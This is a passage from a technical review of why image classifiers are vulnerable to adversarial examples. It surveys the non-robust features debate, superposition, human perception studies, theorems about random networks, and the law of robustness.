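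Some of the correlation may come from the method. The samples start as noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the set is close, they barely move and remain almost pure noise, so their participation ratio is high whatever the set's shape. The 90% threshold also excludes many photographs that robust networks classify correctly from those networks' sets, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them at least 95%. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive number would change the set without changing the network's predictions.

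The number of dimensions also does not determine how close errors lie to an image. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random CIFAR-10-sized image to a randomly placed ellipsoid, a stretched ball. As the ellipsoid's number of dimensions increased from a few to all 3,072, the distance fell from about 22 to about 7. But the largest perturbation allowed in the usual CIFAR-10 test has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and Ford and colleagues found errors much closer than that. The calculation supports the idea that errors get closer as dimensions increase, but it does not explain why they are as close as they are.

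The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, while people also recognise cats in drawings, negatives and noisy pictures. The set of all inputs that people would call a cat must therefore be larger than the set of cat photographs, and nobody has measured its dimensions. It is also unknown whether training a network to reduce the dimensions of its sets would make it more robust, since none of the 18 networks were trained to do so.

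## Useful patterns that people do not see, 2019 to 2026

Geometry can explain why an error lies close to an image, but not what a perturbation adds to the image. The perturbation might add a meaningless pattern that one network happens to react to, as Tanay and Griffin's overfitting account implies, or a pattern that real members of the wrong class also have. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued for the second possibility. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses any pattern that helps predict the class. The paper claimed that some of these patterns are too faint for people to notice and that a small perturbation can reverse them.

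### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. Its usefulness is

E[y · f(x)]

where E is the average over labelled images. The feature is useful if this average is clearly positive, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. Its usefulness under attack is

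E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)]

where S is the set of allowed perturbations. A feature is robust if this second average is also positive. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive first average and a negative second one, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The two-class task of Tsipras and colleagues has one robust feature and one non-robust feature. If the single large value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, its usefulness is 0.90. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The mean of the 10,000 faint values has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same perturbation lowers its usefulness to −0.95. Ordinary training favours the faint values because they predict the class better, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on them.

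Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how adversarial training shifts this balance when each class follows a normal distribution. Suppose two measurements both average +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Alone, the first indicates the correct class 54% of the time and the second 84%. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by its variance, so it gives the second measurement 100 times as much weight, although a change of 0.1 is enough to cancel its information. For a close approximation of adversarial training, they proved that the classifier behaves as if each variance σ² were

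σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the permitted perturbation. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the second measurement gets only about nine times as much weight as the first. As in Tanay and Griffin's account, the vulnerable direction is one in which the data hardly vary. The difference is that this direction really does help to predict the class.

### Training on images without the faint patterns

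If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to decide which features to keep.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes a training set made from CIFAR-10 with a robust network, one trained to resist small changes to its input. For each training image, the researchers recorded the values that this network computes just before its last layer. They then took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same values. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Anything the robust network ignores should still come from the second image, whose class is unrelated to the label, so it cannot help a new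 network predict the label. For comparison, they made another set in the same way with an ordinary network.

They trained new networks on both sets without adversarial training and tested them on the original test images. The perturbation sizes are ℓ2 norms.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
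| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. New networks with a different design showed the same pattern, so the adjusted images did not simply encode one network's weights.

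This is good evidence that the training images affect robustness. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same researchers noted that it is also evidence against blaming residual blocks or batch normalisation alone, because a network with both became partly robust when trained on the adjusted images. But the new network got its robustness from one that had already undergone adversarial training, and it was less robust than that earlier network. The experiment also does not identify which patterns were missing from the adjusted images.

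### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether the perturbations themselves contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network was likely to assign it to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the image with that class. They made two sets of images this way. In one, they chose the class at random. In the other, they always took the next class on the list, so every deer was labelled "dog". To a person, nearly all the labels in both sets look wrong.

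A new network, trained only on one of these sets, then had to classify unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the ImageNet results, since guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet groups are very unequal, with "dog" covering 118 of the 203 classes used.

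The result for "next class on the list" is the stronger evidence. In that set, images of deer are labelled "dog", so a network that learned from their visible content would label real deer as dogs and get almost every test image wrong. Only the perturbation links the images labelled "dog" to real dogs. If it were a quirk of the first network, a new network could learn to recognise it, but this would not help it classify real photographs. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. It gave the label paired with the visible content in training, such as "dog" for a deer, for only 16.2%.

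When Ilyas and colleagues calculated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and followed the visible content for 65.5%. This fits their account, because a robust network should hardly use the faint patterns that a small perturbation can change.

The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to find the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the set with "next class" labels, then trained five network designs on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set.

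### Repetitions and objections

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but they independently rebuilt the experiments that used wrong labels and got the same effect. The dispute was therefore about what the results mean.

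The perturbations may slightly strengthen ordinary, visible features of the target class. A faint trace of dog colouring could help a classifier if the labels are random, because nothing else in the images then predicts the label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on only ten features that he could prove were robust. When trained on the set with random labels, it classified 23.5% of the test images correctly, so robust features explain at least part of that result. When trained on the set with "next class" labels, it classified only 6.81% correctly, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the second set to rule out this explanation.

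Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a flaw in the definition. Suppose one measurement is +1 or −1 according to the class, and another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The first measurement plus 1,000 times the second still predicts the class well, but changing the second by 0.01 shifts the total by 10. The combination therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although it predicts the class only through the first measurement, which is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this, but answered that such combinations could not have produced their results, because a perturbation would change only the noise, and the new network would link the useful part to the wrong label.

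*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on patterns shared between networks. Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 as the target and ten more from different random weights. At each step of the search, he changed the image to push the target network towards a chosen wrong class and the other ten towards the correct class. With an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, these perturbations made the target network predict the chosen class 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network did so only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time.

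He then repeated the experiment with "next class" labels. The table compares his results with the original ones. The last column is the share of test images for which the network followed the visible content of its training images and gave the next class on the list.

| Perturbations in the training set | Correct class | Next class on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network, ℓ2 norm 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
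| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network, ℓ2 norm 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary, ℓ2 norm 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, ℓ2 norm 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary, ℓ∞ norm 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, ℓ∞ norm 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from the non-transferring perturbations, but these may still contain useful patterns. Moving an image towards its correct class for ten other networks could strengthen faint patterns of that class, which would also teach the new network to rely on the visible content. With Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm, the network relied on the visible content more often than on the faint patterns, so which of the two a network uses depends on how the researchers make the set.

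Nakkiran also built a task that he considered free of non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through its 10,000 training images. After it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. In this task the vulnerability comes from overfitting, the cause that Tanay and Griffin had proposed.

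Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause. They had claimed that removing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough, since an accurate network can still rely on fragile patterns. Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, which Engstrom and colleagues regarded as support for their explanation of transfer.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 for two passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, had it label the 50,000 images in that set, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another test, a network trained on MNIST digits assigned digit labels to Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, such as "8" for a dress. A second network, trained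 only on those pictures and labels, classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concluded that a trained network's wrong labels pass on information about what it has learned.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that information passes from one network to the other, but argued that their account predicts this. A network that labels a horse on grass "frog" may have learned that green backgrounds often go with frogs, and another network can learn the same link from the error. They added that Nakkiran's images also had labels that matched the first network's predictions, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. Wallace's results show that a network can also learn from wrongly labeled images that are not adversarial examples. They do not explain the "next class" result, because the researchers fixed those labels in advance, so information about the first network could enter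 only through the perturbations.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treated reliance on the faint patterns as one case of a wider problem, in which networks use superficial clues that stop working when the images change. Reliance on texture or snowy backgrounds would be another case.

The faint patterns can also be used to sabotage training. Nakkiran reasoned that if deer images perturbed towards "dog" and labelled "dog" teach a network to recognise dogs, then the same images with their correct label, "deer", should teach it to call dogs deer. He calculated from the original figures that invisible changes to every CIFAR-10 training image could make a network give the intended wrong answer 43.7% of the time.

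### Features that interfere with one another

Gorton and Lewis proposed a different cause in 2025. They assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its output values, with the distance along that direction giving the feature's strength. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because each active feature adds only a little to the others, and a negative constant can cancel these small additions.

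An attacker can make the small additions accumulate. Suppose one feature overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.02 each. If five of those are fully active in an ordinary image, they add at most 0.1 to the first feature's value, which the negative constant can remove. If a perturbation activates all 1,000 by 0.05, they add 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the feature were present. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account describes the same kind of sum, but over pixels instead of features.

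To test this, Gorton and Lewis extended a small model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had studied in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 values and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers controlled superposition through the data, because a model stores more features in its 20 values when most features are zero in most examples. They trained 30 models with different proportions of active features and attacked each with perturbations of 10% of the average input norm. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features interfered about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

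These experiments change one factor and measure the effect on the other. Most explanations of adversarial examples have not been tested this way. But the models reconstruct artificial inputs rather than classify images. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

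Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in real networks, because nobody knows the full list of features in such a network. They compared ImageNet ResNet18s, one trained normally and the others adversarially with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Their measure used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions in a large learned set. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition.

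They also counted how many directions were active in attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 for unaltered images to 351 after projected gradient descent, which would be expected if the attack works by activating many overlapping features. After the fast gradient sign method, it was only 128. An autoencoder might also use more directions for any unfamiliar input. Comparing attacked images with images altered by random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

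The ResNet18 results do not establish that superposition makes image classifiers vulnerable. Researchers have no method for changing superposition directly in a trained image network, so Gorton and Lewis could observe how changing robustness affects superposition, but not how changing superposition affects robustness. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they cannot say how much superposition matters. The better reconstruction also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network discard faint patterns, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect.

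Ilyas and colleagues hold that a perturbation towards "dog" contains patterns that real dogs have, whereas Gorton and Lewis hold that it can consist of many unrelated features that merely overlap with "dog" inside the network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the experiment with wrong labels works because these combinations still involve useful parts of the network. But a second network would presumably benefit only if its features overlapped in similar ways. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations might exploit overlaps peculiar to one network, but nobody has shown this. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still list reliance on non-robust features as one of several proposed mechanisms.

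### Whether the same perturbations influence people

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a human phenomenon because only people regard the faint patterns as meaningless. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people might not recognise these patterns because their eyesight is too coarse or because their minds cannot grasp fine detail spread over a whole image.

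Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tested whether perturbations calculated for networks affect people. They used ten Inception and residual networks, each with an added first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does, so the perturbations could not depend on detail that people cannot see. Each perturbation had to push all ten networks towards the wrong class, which favours patterns that many networks share.

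Thirty-eight people chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten random black-and-white patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The exposure was short enough that people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a slight influence could show up in their accuracy. It also limited the time for feedback within the brain, a process the networks lack.

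A perturbation could make people less accurate just by degrading the image, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested images with the perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation degrades the image to a similar degree but should no longer resemble the target class. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog", so any preference for "dog" would have to come from the perturbation.

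Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices under these conditions. This does not mean that people make the same errors as networks when they have time to look, because the researchers kept the perturbations weak enough for a person with unlimited time to recognise the original object.

The perturbations were also much stronger than those in the experiments with wrong labels. Their ℓ∞ norm was 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 40 when neither answer was correct, and people could notice them. In a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 32 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 49 when values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whereas Ilyas and colleagues allowed at most 3 for ImageNet. Perturbations of this size can include visible features of the target class. Elsayed and colleagues noted that perturbations designed to fool many networks, or to work from many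 angles, sometimes look meaningful. For example, an image of a cat, altered so that networks would classify it as a computer, gained computer-like details.

People can also often guess a network's mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that when people had to choose which label a computer would give an adversarial image, they did well above chance for most images. But the changes in such tests can be conspicuous. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) used digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and photographs with a small altered patch near the border. These tests also ask people to guess a machine's answer, which is a different task from naming the object.

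Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, extended the claim to subtler changes. Their finding weakens the idea that people are completely blind to the patterns networks use, but it fits a more modest version of Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which people are slightly sensitive to some of these patterns but rely far more on the object's visible shape.

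## Proofs that random networks can be fooled, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, mathematicians have proved that if a network's weights are drawn at random, a tiny perturbation of a fixed input almost certainly changes the sign of the output. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, believed theirs was the first such result for the ℓ2 norm. These theorems depend on the network, whereas the theorems about spheres and cubes depend on the distribution of the images and so cannot explain why a network fails on data that another classifier handles well.

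### What untrained networks can show

The theorems assume random weights because these follow a known distribution, and sums over thousands of them are almost predictable. Nobody has a formula for the weights that training produces. Training starts from random weights, however, so the theorems do describe a network just before its first training step.

In these proofs, a random network has a single output whose sign stands for one of two classes. A perturbation fools the network if it changes that sign, whether or not the original sign was correct, because the network has not learned a task. The results show that a network can be sensitive to small perturbations without overfitting or unusual training images. They do not rule out that training removes this sensitivity, because the theorems require weights that are independent of the input, and training fits the weights to the images. Bartlett,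 Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, left open whether trained networks remain as close to linear as random ones.

### Three steps to a change of sign

Most of the proofs share one argument, which is easiest to follow in the two-layer network that Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied. The input x has d values of size about 1, and the output is

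f(x) = (a₁ · σ(w₁·x) + … + aₖ · σ(wₖ·x)) / √k

where σ is the ReLU and k is the number of hidden units. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every entry of the weight vectors w comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d.

The typical size of the output does not depend on d or k. Each w·x is a sum of d products, each with a variance of about 1/d, so its standard deviation is about 1. The ReLU halves the average square, and the random signs make the products of different units cancel on average. The average square of f(x) is therefore ½, which gives a typical size of 0.71.

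The gradient is the sum of the vectors a·w over the active units, those with a positive w·x, divided by √k. Each w has length about 1 and about half the units are active, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.

The gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off, and few units switch near the original image, so the gradient hardly changes there. A perturbation of length 1 in a direction fixed in advance changes a unit's input, w·x, by about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the change is about 0.0026, and only about one unit in 1,200 switches.

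Moving the input against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output at an almost constant rate of 0.71 per unit of distance. A step of length 1 is typically enough to reach zero, and a step of length 2 is enough in about 95% of random networks. The input has a length of √150,528, or about 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of it. This confirms the linear account of 2014 for random networks.

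The third step is the hardest to prove, because the gradient depends on the weights, so its direction is not fixed in advance. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the gradient changes little in all directions at once. They covered the neighbourhood of the input with a fine grid and bounded the chance of a large change at every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the chance at each point has to be exponentially small.

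Bubeck and colleagues also measured random networks with one to six hidden layers. The average step needed to change the output's sign stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, as the argument predicts. With one hidden layer, the search changed the sign for every input once d and k exceeded 50. The second result is weaker evidence because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which at d = 50 is about 14 units, twice the length of the input.

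For ReLU networks, the proof also works with a direction that does not depend on the input, the sum of a·w over all units. The output changes by about 0.5 per unit of distance along this direction, so the step must be about 1.4 times as long. A step against it changes the sign of the output for most inputs with a positive output, and a step along it does so for most inputs with a negative output. This is a simple model of the universal perturbations that fool trained networks.

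### More layers and any width

Daniely and Schacham had proved their result for networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof does not require the function to be nearly linear. A random weight matrix with far more columns than rows can still produce an output in every direction after the ReLU has set many of its inputs to zero. The gradient therefore keeps at least a constant length throughout a neighbourhood of the input, and following it far enough must change the sign of the network's output. They used gradient flow, the path of infinitely many tiny gradient steps, and conjectured that the result also holds for other widths and for convolutional networks.

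Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any constant depth, provided the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. Their proof builds a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all earlier ones. The layer's outputs for all nearby inputs lie in a space of fewer dimensions, so the new grid needs fewer points.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. They showed only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for a single-step attack. In a two-layer network, the gradient depends on the first weight matrix W through the values Wx, which determine the active units, and through the rest of W. When the weights are normally distributed, these two parts are independent, so the proof can hold Wx fixed and treat the rest as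 newly drawn. The result covers nearly all non-constant activations, the non-linear functions between layers.

Whether a small perturbation changes a random network's output can depend on the scale of the input. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation function that is zero below 1. If the inputs are so small that no unit's pre-activation reaches 1, the output is zero and a small perturbation does not change it.

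Depth needs a limit too. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d can compute an almost constant function, which no small perturbation can push across zero. A formula for wide random ReLU layers shows why. If two inputs have an angle with cosine u between them, the cosine after one layer is about

(u · (π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)) / π.

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. In a very deep network, all inputs end up pointing in almost the same direction, and the last layer gives them the same sign.

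### Rotations and waves in convolutional networks

The full weight matrix of a convolutional layer contains many repeated numbers, so proofs that assume independent weights do not apply directly. Daniely (2025) used rotations instead of the gradient in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*.

At each position, an input has one value per channel, such as red, green and blue. These values form a vector, and Daniely applies the same rotation to the vectors at all positions. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights in the opposite direction, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Over the random choice of weights, the network's output therefore has the same distribution for the original input as for a randomly rotated copy.

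Suppose the output is positive for a substantial fraction of the rotated copies of the input and negative for another. In high dimensions, if a set contains a substantial fraction of all rotations, almost every rotation lies close to that set. Almost every copy is therefore close to some copies with positive outputs and some with negative outputs. By symmetry, the same is very likely true of the original input.

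The remaining task is to show that both signs occur often enough. If every activation is odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), negating the input negates the output. With an even number of channels, the negated input is also a rotated copy, so the two signs occur exactly equally often. For ReLU networks, Daniely drew several random copies and proved that their outputs almost certainly include both signs.

This argument shows that a perturbation exists but gives no way to find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) returns to the three-step argument and proves that one gradient step is enough to find a perturbation when the activations are smooth. Showing that the gradient hardly changes required a limit on how much a random convolutional layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs.

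The proof splits feature maps into waves, as in a Fourier transform. With wrap-around edges, a convolution turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency and only mixes the channels. The matrix for a layer with 64 input channels on a 224 by 224 grid has about 3.2 million columns, but it splits into separate blocks with at most 128 columns each. Standard results on random matrices limit how much one block stretches its input. The chance that a block exceeds this limit is so small that the sum of these chances over all frequencies is below 1%.

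The table compares the six results and gives distances as a share of the input's length. In the fully connected rows, d is the number of input values.

| Result | Network | Depth | Width | Activation | Distance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | Constant | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | About 1/√d, times a logarithmic factor | Gradient flow or many small steps |
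| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected | Two layers | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d | ReLU or smooth | About 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | Constant | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | About 1/√d, times a factor that grows with depth | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Constant | Any that grows with d | Nearly any | Slightly more than 1/√d | One gradient step |
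| Daniely | Convolutional | Constant for ReLU, any for odd activations | Any for odd activations; a lower limit for ReLU | ReLU or odd | About 1/√(channels), less for typical inputs | None |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Constant | Cannot grow much from layer to layer | Smooth, not ReLU | About 1/√(all input values) | One gradient step |

As stated, none of the six theorems covers residual connections, because they all define a network as a plain chain of layers. But Daniely's argument for odd activations would extend to some residual networks. It requires only that the layers after the first are independent of it and that flipping the sign of their input flips the sign of their output. A residual block x + φ(x) meets the second condition whenever φ does. The argument would not extend to the usual residual networks, because they use ReLUs, which are not odd.

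### How large the constants are

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and most leave their constants unspecified. The numbers the proofs do give are far too large for real images. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ · log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer, C = 1 and a largest width of 150,528 (the number of values in a 224 × 224 RGB image), that is about 10²⁵⁸ units. The two conditions that Bubeck and colleagues place on ReLU networks cannot both hold for an image of this size if their unspecified constants equal 1.

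The constants in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem allow a step longer than 14,000 even for a single convolutional layer, while the whole image has a length of only 388. The theorem also requires the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 by 224 grid, one part of the proof guarantees nothing with fewer than about 2,300 channels, and a colour photograph has three. Daniely's theorem is also uninformative for photographs, because even with four channels its limit on the perturbation is longer than the input. With 512 channels, it guarantees with 95% probability a perturbation of at most 48% of the input's length, or roughly 2% for a typical input with many positions.

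None of this makes the 1/√d scale wrong. Bubeck and colleagues' measurements suggest the true constants are moderate, and researchers rarely try to make the constants in such proofs small. But for a network and an image of ordinary size, the evidence for it comes from the measurements and the approximate calculation, not the theorems.

### Whether trained networks follow the same scale

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaled to a Euclidean length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent changed the network's answer within a few units of the original image, compared with a distance on the order of 1 for random networks.

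The table compares the perturbation scale for random networks with the average perturbation that DeepFool needed to fool trained networks in the 2015 measurements. Both are given as a share of the image's length.

| Images | Values per image | 1/√d | DeepFool on trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

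The trained networks are within a factor of two of the random scale on photographs, but three to six times as stable on MNIST. The close match on ImageNet may be partly a coincidence, because two effects offset each other. A network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries that an image could cross, which shortens the distance to the nearest one, while training widens the margins and lengthens that distance.

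Adversarial training can also make a network resist perturbations of this scale. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 is 1.8% of the length of a mid-grey image, which is exactly the scale for random networks. Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified most images correctly under attacks of this size, so the architecture alone does not determine whether a network is fooled at this distance.

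### Which solution gradient descent finds

Other theorems cover trained networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-robust Networks* (2022), Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. Their result applies to two-layer ReLU networks that classify every training example correctly. Montanari and Wu note that it holds only for at most about √d training examples.

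An example with 100 training inputs shows why fragile solutions are attractive. Each input has 10,000 values and length 100, and all are perpendicular to one another. A linear classifier can use the sum of the inputs in one class minus the sum of those in the other as its weights. It classifies every training input correctly, but a perturbation of length 10 can bring any of them to the decision boundary. A network with a separate unit for each training input that responds only to inputs near it could keep every prediction correct for perturbations up to length 50.

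The linear solution needs much smaller weights. If gradient descent runs long enough, it tends towards solutions whose weights are small for the margin they achieve. Vardi and colleagues proved that, in their setting, small changes to the input can fool every such solution.

Real image collections do not meet the conditions of these proofs. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, far more than √d, which is 388 for 224 by 224 colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, and its √d is about 55. The inputs must also be nearly perpendicular, but photographs with values between 0 and 1 are far from perpendicular because none of their values are negative.

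Spencer Frei and colleagues relaxed the first condition in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They assumed that the data form clusters and required only the cluster centres, not the individual examples, to be nearly perpendicular, which allows many more examples. They proved that gradient descent finds a two-layer network that classifies new examples well but can be fooled by small changes, even though robust networks exist. Image classifiers show the same combination in experiments, but the theorem still does not cover convolutions, deeper networks or realistic photographs.

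In 2023, Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi directly linked trained networks to random ones. They studied two-layer networks whose training data vary in only some directions. Each training step changes a unit's first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction perpendicular to all the inputs. A small perturbation in such a direction can change the prediction. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust to these perturbations. This explanation is close to Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. Real photographs vary slightly in most directions, so training can change the weights in those directions, but perhaps only slowly.

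### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), asked how many adjustable numbers a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d values each, and the labels contain some random noise that the model also fits. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

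√(n · d / p).

About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but by this law a smooth fit needs about n · d.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over random inputs. The chance that such a function matches the noise in n labels is therefore only about exp(−n · d/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about n · d/L², which gives the formula.

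For ImageNet, n · d is about 1.3 million times 150,528, or 2 × 10¹¹. With ResNet-101's 44.5 million weights, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 66. But the theorem assumes inputs that spread out in all d dimensions, and photographs do not. The conclusion for real images therefore depends almost entirely on how many dimensions they do spread out in. If that number were 20, as Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs of one class, n · d would be only 26 million, and ResNet-101 would already have enough weights.

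The law also depends on noise in the labels, since without it a simple smooth function might fit the data with few parameters. On Nakkiran's black and white images, for example, a network became fragile only after it had fitted the wrong labels. The law gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile if training does not find a smooth solution. It is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust classification needs larger networks, but it does not explain why the undefended networks of 2026, many far larger than ResNet-101, still fail under attack.
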